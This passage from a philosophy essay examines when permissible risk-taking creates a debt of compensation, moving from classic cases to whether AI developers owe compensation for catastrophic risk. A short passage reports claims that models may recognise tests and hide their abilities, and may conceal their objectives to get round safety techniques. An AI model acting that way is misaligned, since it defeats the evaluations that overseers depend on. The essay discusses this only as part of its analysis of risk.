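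Smith's own solution is to measure risk by what he calls the normic account, on which an outcome's risk is higher the less explanation it would need. If the roulette victim died, nobody would ask how that could have happened, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If making toast killed the man next door, his death would need an explanation such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith proposes that we have a right against risks that are high in this sense, so the roulette player infringes a right and the person making toast does not.

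Smith's account handles the roulette cases well, but it would be a poor guide to what is owed. The hiker may not have infringed the right that Smith describes, because a fire that spreads from a hearth through a wooden cabin needs some explanation, such as a spark on a rug or a cracked chimney. Yet the owner's expected loss is still $200. Smith does not offer his account as a replacement for probability, and he allows that there may be a right against each kind of risk. Calculating how much to charge for a risk requires its probability.

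### Thomson's stove

In *Imposing Risks*, Thomson describes accidentally causing her neighbour's death by turning on her stove. She claims that she ought not to have caused the death, but that she was permitted to turn on the stove. In *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), Zimmerman argues that these claims cannot both be true. He accepts that she was permitted to turn on the stove, so he denies that she ought not to have caused the death.

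The two verdicts seem to conflict. She caused the death only by turning on the stove, so she could have avoided causing it only by leaving the stove off. If she ought not to have caused the death, it seems to follow that she ought to have left the stove off.

Thomson's later book avoids the conflict by giving up the other verdict. In her example, a man comes home at nine in the evening, as he always does, and flips his hallway light switch. Through a series of coincidences nobody could have predicted, this releases a flash of electricity in the house next door and badly burns his neighbour. Thomson now says that he ought not to have flipped the switch, though he was not at fault, and that he infringed the neighbour's claim not to be harmed. She thinks that "ought" usually depends on the facts, whether or not the agent knows them. She says it would be weird for bystanders who could see what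 was coming to tell the man that he ought not to flip the switch if they explain why, but that he may if they don't explain.

On this view, whether someone infringed a right depends on what her act caused. The cook whose stove kills nobody has infringed no right against harm, and neither has the hiker, since the cabin did not burn. She says that even the man with the light switch owes his neighbour no compensation, partly because he was not at fault.

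If turning on the stove was permissible, as Zimmerman holds, it can only be because, as far as anyone could tell, it was extremely unlikely to kill. The hiker may burn the chairs because her life matters more than they do, but a hot meal does not matter more than a neighbour's life. Zimmerman's verdict therefore implies that what people may do depends on the risk at the time, not on the outcome.

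McCarthy assumes that people have a right not to be put at risk of harm, and this leads him to deny that they have a separate right not to be harmed. Someone who knowingly breaks your arm imposes a risk of a broken arm with a probability of one, so the right against risk already covers the injury. Denying the separate right also avoids the absurd result that a driver who injured someone would owe her compensation twice, once for the risk and once for the injury.

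None of this means the cook owes her neighbour's family anything. Under McCarthy's rules, a person is liable only if she knew or ought to have known she was imposing the risk. In a real case from Utah, an irrigation company's blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm so badly that they killed 230 of their young. The court held that the company did not have to pay, because nobody could have anticipated that the mink would react this way.

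### Is bearing a risk a cost?

Even if the owner had a right against the risk, the compensation thesis implies that he is owed nothing unless the risk left him worse off. Several writers have argued that a risk of harm is itself a harm, but Rowe rejects three of their arguments in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021).

John Oberdiek appeals to autonomy, which requires having enough acceptable options. If someone lays a trap on a path, she takes away your option of walking there safely, even if you never go near it. Rowe replies that if we understand risk in terms of evidence, as Oberdiek does, it exists only in somebody's mind and cannot interfere with anyone's options. His example is a would-be killer who reasonably believes that one of the six chambers of her gun holds a bullet, when it holds a blank. She acts wrongly, but her victim is never in danger. Tom Parr and Adam Slavny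 had made a similar point about pure risks.

Claire Finkelstein argues that a risk sets back people's interests because they prefer not to face it. By risk she means an objective probability, which does not depend on what anyone believes. Rowe imagines a machine with twenty lottery balls that will fire a gun at a man on a park bench if it draws number thirteen. A perfect predictor can tell that it will draw another number. A guardian of the man's interests who knew this would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, so Rowe concludes that the risk was not harming the man.

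Adriana Placani argues that imposing a risk on someone can harm them by setting back their interest in being treated with dignity. Rowe answers that using a gun loaded with a blank would insult the person just as much, although it creates no objective risk, so the harm must come from the insult rather than the risk.

This debate will not help the cabin's owner much, whichever side is right. The hiker closed off none of his options, since he was miles away and had no plans to visit. She also didn't treat him with contempt, since she lit the fire to stay alive. Only Finkelstein's argument would clearly apply to him, and Rowe's reply to it seems right about harm.

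But the reply may not settle what people owe. The guardian who pays nothing has information that nobody has in real life. A guardian without it would sensibly pay to have the machine switched off. Rowe says that this takes us back to a kind of risk that exists only in the mind. That is a good reason not to call the risk a harm, but people buy and sell protection against such risks every day, and an insurer keeps the premium even if there is no fire that year.

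Handfield and Pisciotta defend McCarthy's theory in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* They agree that risk is not a harm, but say the theory requires only the claim that imposing a risk infringes a right. The relevant probability is the one a reasonable person would have arrived at from the available evidence. McCarthy adds that someone who bears such a risk is *prospectively* worse off, and that compensating her means making her prospects as good as they would have been without the risk.

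### Nozick on fear and forbidden risks

If money can make up for a risk, why should people not impose any risk they like as long as they pay? Nozick (1974) raises this question about rights in general in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He pictures a person's rights as a boundary and asks why we should ever forbid someone to cross it if he fully compensates the person inside, leaving her no worse off than if he had not crossed.

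Nozick argues, among other things, that full compensation is an unfair price. Suppose a builder would pay up to $5,000 to run a pipe under your garden, and you would accept anything over $1,000. If he may dig first and compensate you later, he pays $1,000 and keeps the whole $4,000 gain. If he has to ask first, you can bargain for a share of it. Nozick calls the price you would have agreed on "market compensation" and points out that nobody can work it out reliably without holding the negotiation.

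Nozick's other main answer is fear. A man who hears that someone broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think her lucky. If a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month," and promises him $2,000 if it happens, he will spend the month afraid. Most people would not feel this way about a stranger who might borrow their car on the same terms. A system that allowed assaults as long as attackers paid compensation would frighten everyone, including people who were never assaulted, and no particular attacker would owe those people anything for their fear. So Nozick thinks we should forbid acts that people fear even when they know they will receive full compensation.

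Fear is the simplest case in which someone may owe something even though the threatened harm never comes, because fear is itself a harm. McCarthy suggests compensating for it by paying a bonus to those who do suffer the threatened harm. If the risk is one in ten and the fear is as bad as losing $50, the bonus would be $500, which gives each person at risk an expected $50. But someone who spent a month in terror and was never injured would reasonably feel that he had received nothing. It seems better to pay people directly for their fear.

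Nozick's arguments leave some room for paying afterwards. He says people may act first and pay later only if getting consent beforehand is impossible or very costly, and only if the act is not one that people fear in this way. The hiker's entry appears to qualify, since she could not reach the owner. Nozick also asks how someone who plans to pay later can know that he will be able to afford it, a worry that becomes important for large risks.

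For some risky activities, Nozick proposes payment in the opposite direction, from the people protected to the person forbidden to act. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but other people may forbid him to drive because the danger is too great. Nozick thinks they must compensate him for the disadvantage, since they are making themselves safer by denying him something that almost everyone else may do. If running a car would have cost him $2,000 a year and taxis cost him $3,000, they reasonably owe him about the $1,000 difference. They owe nothing to someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers, because that is not an ordinary or important part of anyone's life. Smith doubts that this fully explains the difference between the two cases, since making toast would be no worse if hardly anyone owned a toaster.

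Nozick needs this principle to defend the minimal state, which may stop people from enforcing their own rights by unreliable methods if it compensates them. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the defence fails at every step. The principle about the epileptic is still plausible on its own, and it fits badly with a simple right against risk. If his neighbours had a right that he not endanger them, it would be odd for them to have to pay him to respect it. The payment makes more sense if people must put up with some danger from one another and his neighbours are asking for more safety than they are owed.

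### Risks that people impose on each other

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), George Fletcher offers a test for how much danger people must put up with. An injured person has a right to compensation, he argues, if the risk that injured her was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks she was imposing in return. Two planes flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so neither owner is liable for a collision unless someone was negligent. A house does not endanger the planes above it, so if one crashes into it, the airline must pay even if it took every precaution. Most people have pets, children or friends who are a slight danger to the neighbours, and these risks roughly cancel out. Someone who brings an unruly horse into the city exceeds the usual level of risk.

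Fletcher applies the test to *Vincent*, where the ship threatened the dock but the dock did not threaten the ship in the same way. He thinks that if two sailors had tied their boats to the same buoy in rough weather, neither would have owed the other anything for the scrapes. The hiker clearly fails the test, because nothing the owner was doing endangered her property.

The test answers the objection about cooking and driving better than McCarthy's own reply does. Suppose two neighbours each impose on the other a risk with an expected cost of $5 a year. If each had to pay for the risk in advance, the payments would cancel out. So no one owes anything on balance for ordinary cooking, whether or not it infringes a trivial right.

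The reasoning does not extend to someone who faces more risk than she imposes. A woman who walks everywhere is endangered by drivers and poses almost no danger to them. She benefits from roads in other ways, since lorries bring food to the shops she walks to, and these benefits may well outweigh the risk to her. But that depends on her own circumstances and cannot be inferred from the fact that drivers endanger one another. It is also unclear whose risks to compare. Fletcher says that driving is reciprocal among people who drive normally, and that even negligent driving might be reciprocal among negligent drivers. If the group is defined narrowly enough, almost any risk counts as reciprocal.

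Fletcher requires compensation only when a risk injures somebody, but he bases his test on the principle that everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security. A family under a flight path has less security than other people every day, whether or not a plane comes down, so the principle seems to imply that the airline owes them something every day. To justify waiting for an injury, Fletcher would need to say that a reliable promise of payment already restores enough of the family's security.

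### Paying before and paying after

Thomson objected that if imposing a risk infringed a right, we would owe compensation for risks that come to nothing, and we almost never do. McCarthy replies that there are two ways to compensate someone for a risk. Under the Direct Payment Rule, the person who imposes the risk pays its expected cost at once. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, she pays for the whole harm if it happens and nothing if it does not. McCarthy argues that a reliable promise to pay for the harm if it happens is itself compensation for the risk.

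Someone who faces a one-in-ten chance of losing $100, and who cares only about average returns, is fully compensated by $10 now. A guarantee of $100 if she suffers the loss also fully compensates her, because it leaves her no worse off whatever happens. So on McCarthy's view, we do compensate people for risks that never turn into harm, because they have the guarantee even if it never has to be paid.

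The guarantee is usually much cheaper to provide than payments in advance. For a one-in-10,000 risk, the Direct Payment Rule requires 10,000 payments for every one that the Natural Lottery Rule requires. The Direct Payment Rule also requires everyone to know who has endangered whom and by how much. McCarthy calls it "truly delightful" that the guarantee works without anyone knowing the probability. If the risk is ten times greater than people think, payments in advance will be much too small, but a guarantee still covers every victim in full.

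All of this depends on compensation being guaranteed to anyone who suffers the loss. Suppose a company imposes on each of 10,000 people a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million. Paying each of them the expected loss of $100 in advance would cost the company $1 million. Its expected cost is also $1 million if it pays only after losses occur, but the range of possible bills depends on whether the losses are independent of one another.

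| | Independent losses | All lose together or nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | $1 million | $1 million |
| Average bill afterwards | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance that there is no bill | 37 percent | 99.99 percent |
| Bill if things go badly | More than $5 million about once in 1,700 times | $10 billion |

Suppose the company has $50 million. If the losses are independent, more than fifty people would have to be unlucky before it ran out of money, which is practically impossible, so its promise to pay afterwards is worth the full $100 to each person. If everyone loses together, it can give each victim only $5,000, half a percent of the loss, and a one-in-10,000 chance of receiving $5,000 is worth 50 cents. In that case, the company has imposed a risk that costs each person $100 and given them a promise worth 50 cents, so on McCarthy's own reasoning it still owes each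 of them about $99.50 now.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that all *n* people lose *L* each, and let *A* be what the company can pay. If *A* is less than *nL*, the promise is worth *pA*/*n* to each person, and the shortfall is

*p*(*L* − *A*/*n*).

The shortfall is zero if the company could pay everyone in full. It approaches the whole expected loss as the possible damage grows far beyond what the company could pay, which is why the question matters for reactors, dams and, perhaps, AI.

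A promise to compensate someone for harm can be worthless even if the person who made it is solvent. Handfield and Pisciotta take a case from McCarthy in which scientists at a hospital accidentally expose a visitor, Jones, to radiation that gives her a small chance of a lethal cancer. No sum could compensate her once she is dying, but she might have agreed beforehand to run the risk for a reasonable sum. Handfield and Pisciotta therefore suggest paying her that sum without waiting to see whether she falls ill.

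Other difficulties call for a different way of compensating people after they are harmed. Suppose a factory carelessly raises 10,000 people's chance of cancer from 10 to 15 percent. About 1,500 will fall ill, 500 of them because of the factory, and nobody can tell which 500. The chance that the factory caused any given patient's cancer is only one in three, so each patient would probably lose in court. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a rule under which the factory would pay every patient a third of her loss. They also propose a rule under which people who impose risks pay the expected cost into a pool, which compensates whoever suffers harm. In their example, ten drivers each impose on each of the other nine a 5 percent risk of a $200 injury, so each driver owes nine contributions of $10. Unlike a payment of $100 to everybody, a pool keeps the money for the people who are harmed.

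The main weakness of paying in advance is that someone who receives $100 and later loses $1 million is still $999,900 short. Even as payment for the risk alone, $100 is enough only for people who do not mind large gambles. If a person's whole wealth is $1.1 million and her well-being rises with the logarithm of her wealth, she would need about $264 to keep her expected well-being the same. She could use the money to buy insurance, but if everyone would lose at once, the insurer would have to find the same $10 billion that the company could not.

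### When a permissible risk creates a debt

A permissible risk most plausibly calls for compensation before any harm occurs when the people at risk have not agreed to it, impose nothing comparable in return and do not gain enough from the activity to make up for it. The danger must also be one that a reasonable person would have recognised at the time, which excludes the stove and mink cases. Finally, a promise to pay for any harm afterwards must be inadequate, either because the person imposing the risk could not afford to pay or because the money would come too late to help the victims. An adequate promise is itself compensation for the risk, so no payment is due unless harm occurs.

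The case is stronger still if the person imposing the risk chose it freely, unlike the hiker, who did not choose the blizzard. Steel notes that a business may take every reasonable precaution and still know, statistically, that it will injure somebody. The more freely it chose to run that risk, the less it can complain that having to pay is just bad luck.

Someone who owes something before the harm occurs need not pay it in cash. If the problem is that her promise is inadequate, she can secure it, for instance by buying enough insurance or setting aside money that she gets back if nothing happens. She would have to pay each person $99.50 only if nobody could provide this security, which is the case for some disasters.

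The hiker could not buy insurance in a blizzard. If she could have paid $200,000 for the cabin, the owner could rely on her promise to cover its loss, and she owes him nothing for the fire. If she could have paid only $20,000, he was in effect insuring her for the other $180,000 without having agreed to. The expected cost of that was $180, and the owner could point out that insurers keep the premium when the house doesn't burn. An opponent could reply, with Steel, that payment is due only for harmful uses of other people's property, and this use did no harm. Most owners would think it petty to ask for the $180. But if the chance of burning down the cabin had been one in ten, the figure would be $18,000, and it would be much less obvious that asking for some of it was unreasonable.

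Awkwardly, the poorer hiker owes more. A rich hiker who lit the same fire would owe nothing, because she could have paid for the cabin. Karhu's suggested limits on ruinous payments would reduce what the poor hiker has to pay, and a public guarantee for cabin owners would remove the shortfall.

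## Would people who impose catastrophic risk through AI owe compensation?

Companies that develop advanced AI may be imposing a risk on everyone alive without their consent, as the poorer hiker does to the cabin's owner. In the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, published in October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

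Many people think it is wrong to build AI systems that impose catastrophic risk. But if it is permissible, would the builders still owe the rest of us compensation for the risk, as the hiker owes the owner for the chairs?

### What takes the place of the blizzard

The hiker may break in because she would die if she stayed outside. A company that imposes catastrophic risk through AI needs a different justification, and profit is not enough, just as it was not enough for Weinrib's developer with her crane.

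The companies do offer other reasons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic's founding idea was to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company, partly by developing safeguards that competitors then copy. He now wants the whole industry to slow down, but he thinks a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

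Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also want to limit how far AI surpasses people and to have safeguards in place before each step up. Yet in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and mention scientific discovery, treatments for diseases, new businesses and national security.

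The companies say they are preventing something worse, doing a great deal of good, or both. Either claim could justify imposing some risk, but neither shows that the people who bear it are owed no compensation. A city that takes land for a school, for example, also does good, but it still pays the landowner.

### Nobody asked the people at risk

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver who comes to a rising drawbridge and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks his passengers, while Sam Altman, then about to release GPT-5, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

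How people could consent to the risks of advanced AI is unclear. In medicine, a patient's refusal is enough to prevent an operation. If each of the world's eight billion people had the same power over advanced AI, a single refusal would prohibit it, and the same rule would have prohibited most large engineering projects. But if a majority can decide, the people it outvotes have not consented. Häggström therefore thinks that medical informed consent does not suit such decisions. He calls instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

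A vote of this sort might make the risk permissible, but the people who impose it would still owe compensation. Even if a large majority votes for a new school, the city must pay the family whose field it takes. The family's own consent would be different, since an owner can give his land away. A person who knowingly accepts a risk from AI may have waived her own claim to compensation, but not her neighbour's.

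People also differ greatly in what they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working at OpenAI at the time, invented a measure of this called the "Faust parameter". *Should GPT exist?* defines it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson said his own might be as high as 0.02. Häggström describes the figure more broadly, as the risk of extinction below which Aaronson sees no good enough reason to halt AI development. Other readers mistook it for an estimate of the danger. Aaronson gave a separate estimate in a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent, and the chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity at a similar or higher figure.

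A Faust parameter is roughly the greatest risk a person would accept in exchange for the answers to all those questions. Aaronson would accept more than 1 percent, so if AI would provide the answers at that risk, it would be odd for him to ask for money as well. For a woman whose parameter is one in a million, the answers would not come close to making up for the same risk, and Aaronson's willingness to run it does not change that.

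Häggström adds that a limit of 2 percent cannot apply to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If every release carried an independent 2 percent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which is less than one half after 35 releases.

### The argument from the cabin

Applied to AI, the argument about the cabin looks like this:

1. Some people permissibly develop advanced AI.
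2. In doing so, they knowingly impose a risk of death on other people who have not consented to it.
3. Those people have a claim-right that nobody impose this risk on them.
4. Bearing the risk is a cost to them, and nothing else makes up for it.
5. Anyone who knowingly infringes a claim-right owes the right-holder at least partial compensation for the cost, even if she acted permissibly.
6. So the developers owe compensation to the people they put at risk.

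Few people start out certain that AI companies owe them money, so this argument, unlike Feinberg's, needs separate support for the right in premise 3. It also needs the compensation thesis, and premise 5 states a narrower version that is compatible with Spafford's examples of innocent mistakes. The developers have publicly discussed the danger for years, so they are more like the hiker than like the friend who trusted a misleading email.

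Premise 2 does not require the probability of catastrophe to be known or fixed. Häggström concedes that there are no reliable estimates, and Amodei objects to picturing AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. Both points are fair, and both are consistent with the premise. The danger from a car also depends on how carefully its driver drives, but the pedestrian still bears it. If anything, a developer who can choose how large the risk is has less excuse for leaving it uncompensated.

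Premise 3 relies on a right against risk, which is controversial for everyday risks like those of making toast and Sunday driving. The case for this right is stronger here, because the developers themselves say the risk is not small, and the people who bear it impose no comparable risk in return. The first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, is a useful test case. Beforehand, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and thought this very unlikely. The report on the question, which Häggström quotes, still ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The physicists went ahead without asking the rest of the world, and we now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

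It sounds absurd to say that the physicists owed everyone on Earth something, and anyone who thinks AI developers are in debt should be able to explain why. One explanation is that the physicists had good reason to think the probability was tiny, so each person's claim was tiny too, even on the evidence they had. This is better than saying there was never any real danger, because then we could not tell whether a developer owed anything until long after the risk was over, when the debt might be impossible to collect. If the physicists had put the chance at one in ten and gone ahead, it would sound less absurd to say that they owed people something. The strength of the argument about AI therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk. At one in 10³⁰, a figure Häggström uses for a danger not worth "raising an eyebrow over", nobody should ask for compensation.

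### When nobody is left to pay

Premise 4 would be false if the developers could make an adequate promise to pay for any harm. But after human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The promise would be worthless in the case that matters most, so whatever the developers owe for the risk of extinction, they owe before it happens.

A company could survive a smaller disaster but might not be able to compensate the victims. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion on hand, and has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. If an accident killed a million people and each victim's family received $1 million, the bill would be $1 trillion, more than seven times what the company has on hand.

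### People who also gain

The most serious objection to premise 4 is that people at risk from AI may also benefit greatly from it, including through cures for diseases that would otherwise kill them, whereas the cabin's owner gets nothing from the fire in his hearth. If the benefits outweigh the risk for every person exposed to it, nobody is worse off and there is no loss to compensate.

The benefits and risks of AI fall on people differently. Suppose that AI led to treatments that lowered a sick woman's chance of dying in the next ten years from 40 percent to 30 percent, but also added 5 points to everyone's chance of dying in that period. Her overall risk would fall by 5 points. A healthy student whose risk the treatments lowered only from 1 percent to half a percent would see his overall risk rise by 4.5 points. The gains to people like her may help to justify the risk to people like him,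 but they do not compensate him because he receives none of them.

We also have to match benefits to the acts that produce them. If an existing model can already find the treatments, a company cannot count them against the added danger of its next model. Eggert makes the same point about Mina, since the shell that took her leg was not the one that saved her. For customers, only the value of a service above its price can count as compensation. Someone who pays $20 a month for a service worth $30 to her has gained $10.

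Some of the imagined benefits would go to AIs rather than people. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical guest commentary, argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a vast population of blissful AIs. The commentary gives no evidence that any company has made a decision for this reason, and says that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. But if someone did justify the risk this way, the benefit would go to the AIs, so it could not count as compensation to the humans who bore the risk.

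### "Someone else would have built it"

Häggström lists this thought among the likely motives of the companies' leaders and quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". He replies that a motive can explain an action without excusing it, and compares the companies to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone ends up worse off because each acts in his own interest.

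The reply that someone else would have imposed the risk anyway matters for compensation mainly because it affects how we measure the loss. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10 percent whether or not a company took part, because a competitor would do the same work a month later. People are then no worse off than they would have been without the company, but they face a 10 percent risk that they would not face if nobody had infringed their right by imposing it. A pickpocket could not escape his debt to his victim by using the first comparison and pointing out that his partner, a step behind him, would have taken the wallet anyway.

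Someone who takes your wallet infringes your right that *he* not take it, even if someone else would have taken it otherwise. Similarly, a right that a company not endanger you is more than a right to be safe from that danger. The company can infringe it even if someone else would have put you in the same danger.

A debt is sometimes reduced because the loss would have happened anyway, as Pufendorf allowed. If an avalanche was certain to sweep the cabin away the next morning, the hiker would owe little for burning a chair. But if a second hiker was an hour behind her and would have burnt the same chair, most people would still expect the first to pay for it. The owner could not have recovered anything for the avalanche, but the second hiker would have owed him for the chair. It seems wrong that he should lose his claim because two people were prepared to infringe his right instead of one.

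The result is worse with several companies. Suppose there are five, and if any one withdrew, the other four would still create the same 10 percent risk. No single company makes a difference, so on the ordinary baseline none of them owes compensation. Eight billion people then face a 10 percent risk for which no one owes them anything, although the risk exists only because of the companies' actions.

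Amodei's version of the reply is stronger than this, because he claims that Anthropic makes things better. If the risk would be 12 percent without the company and is 10 percent with it, the company lowers the risk by two percentage points. Anthropic would then resemble a nurse who breaks a man's ribs while restarting his heart. If the numbers were right and everyone benefited, it would be hard to insist that Anthropic owed much. Companies that had increased the danger would owe most of the compensation.

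The numbers may be wrong, however. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on its competitors but also accelerates the field. Häggström describes how OpenAI was founded partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. Each founder could say that someone less careful was already building the technology, but each new company also gave the others another competitor to worry about. A company that has made its rivals hurry cannot treat their speed as something it had no part in. Since the amount a company owes depends on the estimate, the company should not make the estimate itself.

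### Who would owe it

The accounts of the hiker's debt differ on who would owe compensation here. If the debt comes from infringing a right, the companies owe it, because they decide to build and release the systems. If it comes from having gained at other people's expense, the shareholders owe it too. On Steel's view, the people whose interests made the risk permissible owe it, so who they are depends on which justification we accept. If the justification is that democracies must not fall behind authoritarian states, the citizens of those democracies should pay, presumably through their governments, and people in countries that gain no protection have the best claim to be paid. If the justification is that AI will cure diseases, almost everyone both owes compensation and is owed it, and only the people who gain much would owe anything on balance to those who gain little.

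A company that makes money from the risk cannot easily claim that it acted only for others. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is profitable and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year. Steel could answer that profit is irrelevant unless it was what justified the risk, just as a paid lifeguard owes nothing extra for earning a wage. That seems right about wages, but less right about the owners of a company whose value rises because it risks other people's lives.

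The law makes companies tell investors what could go wrong. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second kind of prospectus for AI. A person who reads the prospectus and buys shares has accepted a financial risk in the hope of a gain. Her neighbour, who buys none, faces the same physical danger as she does without having accepted any risk. The law also normally limits an investor's liability to the money she put in, so the neighbour would bear much of the loss in a catastrophe.

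Users help to pay for AI, but most of them probably owe one another nothing, because by Fletcher's test people who use AI in ordinary ways expose each other to about the same very small additional risk. People who never use AI don't impose that risk in return, so users may owe them something, but any one user would owe so little that it would cost more to collect than it was worth.

States more plausibly owe compensation. A government that could forbid a risk but permits it for the public's benefit resembles the city of McKinney in Vicki Baker's case. But a government may owe less for failing to stop a company from building an AI system than for building the system itself.

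Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous reasoning. The median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 on most. Members of the public who are affected by AI without necessarily using it were rated 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures.

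The experts were rating responsibility, which Saeri and colleagues defined as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. Obligation meant how far an actor should lead efforts to address the risk, so a high rating does not necessarily mean that the actor would owe compensation. A fire brigade, for example, has a strong obligation to put out fires and is better able to do it than anyone else, but it does not owe you a new house if yours burns down. Regulators may likewise deserve a 5 because only they can make everyone comply, even if they have done nothing to create the danger. Causal influence is more relevant to compensation, but it is only one part of the rating.

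The ratings are still relevant because a developer who had a duty to reduce a risk and could have done so, but did not, has a weaker claim to have acted permissibly and a weaker excuse for not paying. But an accountable actor owes compensation only if it also left someone worse off and either infringed that person's right or gained at that person's expense. The study does not address these conditions, though its finding that the most responsible actors are not the most vulnerable explains why people might ask whether compensation is owed.

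### What one engineer could owe

Thousands of people may work on a single AI system, and an engineer who accepts the argument might wonder how much of the compensation she owes. Her share varies enormously depending on the method used to divide the total.

One method is to divide the expected harm equally among the people who built the model. Häggström calculates that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people kills 8,000 on average. If 4,000 people built it, each is responsible for two expected deaths and, at $1 million a death, owes $2 million. If the risk is 1 percent, each owes $20 billion. Almost no one could pay that, and a person who acted permissibly would not have to try, by Karhu's reasoning about ruinous payments. The method also wrongly assigns the same share to the chief executive who approved the release and the engineer who maintained the payroll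 software.

A second method counts only the difference she made. If the company would have hired someone almost as good, that difference may be close to zero, and it may be negative if she spent her time on safeguards. An engineer therefore has good reason to think carefully about which job to take. But the method fails as a way of dividing a debt, as it did with the five companies, because 4,000 replaceable people could together build the whole system and owe nothing.

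The third is based on what she gained. If she earns $500,000 a year and could have earned $300,000 elsewhere, the work brings her an extra $200,000. Shared among eight billion people, that is about a four-hundredth of a cent each. She could at least pay this, but nobody would notice receiving it.

It makes more sense to treat the debt as the company's and to ask what an employee should give up so that the company can pay. Bazargan-Forward's reasoning about the hired bodyguard also implies that she should not have to bear the whole debt herself. If she owns $2 million of the company's shares and the company uses a tenth of its value to compensate people for the risk, she contributes $200,000 without anyone having to work out which deaths are attributable to her. Her personal duty would be to accept this loss, and perhaps to argue within the company for paying the compensation. If the company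 pays nothing, she might give some of her gains to reduce the danger, but it is doubtful that any particular person could demand this from her as a debt.

### If building it is wrong

Everything so far has assumed premise 1, which Häggström rejects. He thinks it is morally impermissible for the companies to keep building more powerful systems when they cannot give meaningful guarantees that these will not one day kill everyone. He thinks the present risk is well into double-digit percentages, and that developers must show that the risk is small before they release anything. He does not base his objection on expected deaths, because he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

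In his view, their safety tests cannot show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, a model that can recognise a test may hide its abilities, and the testers are exposed to a dangerous model while they examine it. Anthropic's warnings to investors lend some support to the second point. Nolan reports that the company acknowledges its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result.

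Slowing down does not satisfy Häggström either. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. His reply, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), recalls his comparison with a driver in thick fog who knows he is somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Häggström says that slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 is not enough and that the driver has to stop.

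If he is right, it would be perverse to respond by working out a fair payment. Like the burglar who leaves a cheque, a company that paid everyone for an impermissible risk would still be acting wrongly, and it would have to stop. People might also come to see the payment as the price of a licence to impose the risk. Someone who thinks that no sum could make up for a 10 percent chance of losing her family is refusing to accept that risk, and it would be a mistake to treat her refusal as a demand for a very large sum.

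But wrongdoers owe compensation too. If the companies have already exposed people to a risk they had no right to impose, they would still owe compensation for that even if they stopped now. Payment is irrelevant only to whether they may continue.

A defender of the companies could say that Häggström's verdict is about the race, and that a single company faces a different choice. If the others will carry on regardless, one careful company may reduce the danger by staying in. Häggström's remedy is regulation followed by binding international agreements, which would apply to all the companies, and he doubts that China's leaders are any more eager to destroy the world than America's. Both sides could be right. Each company might act permissibly, given what the others are doing, even though the companies together act wrongly. The people at risk would then have a complaint against the group, even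 if they had none against any member for taking part, and the members could reasonably be expected to share the cost of compensating them.

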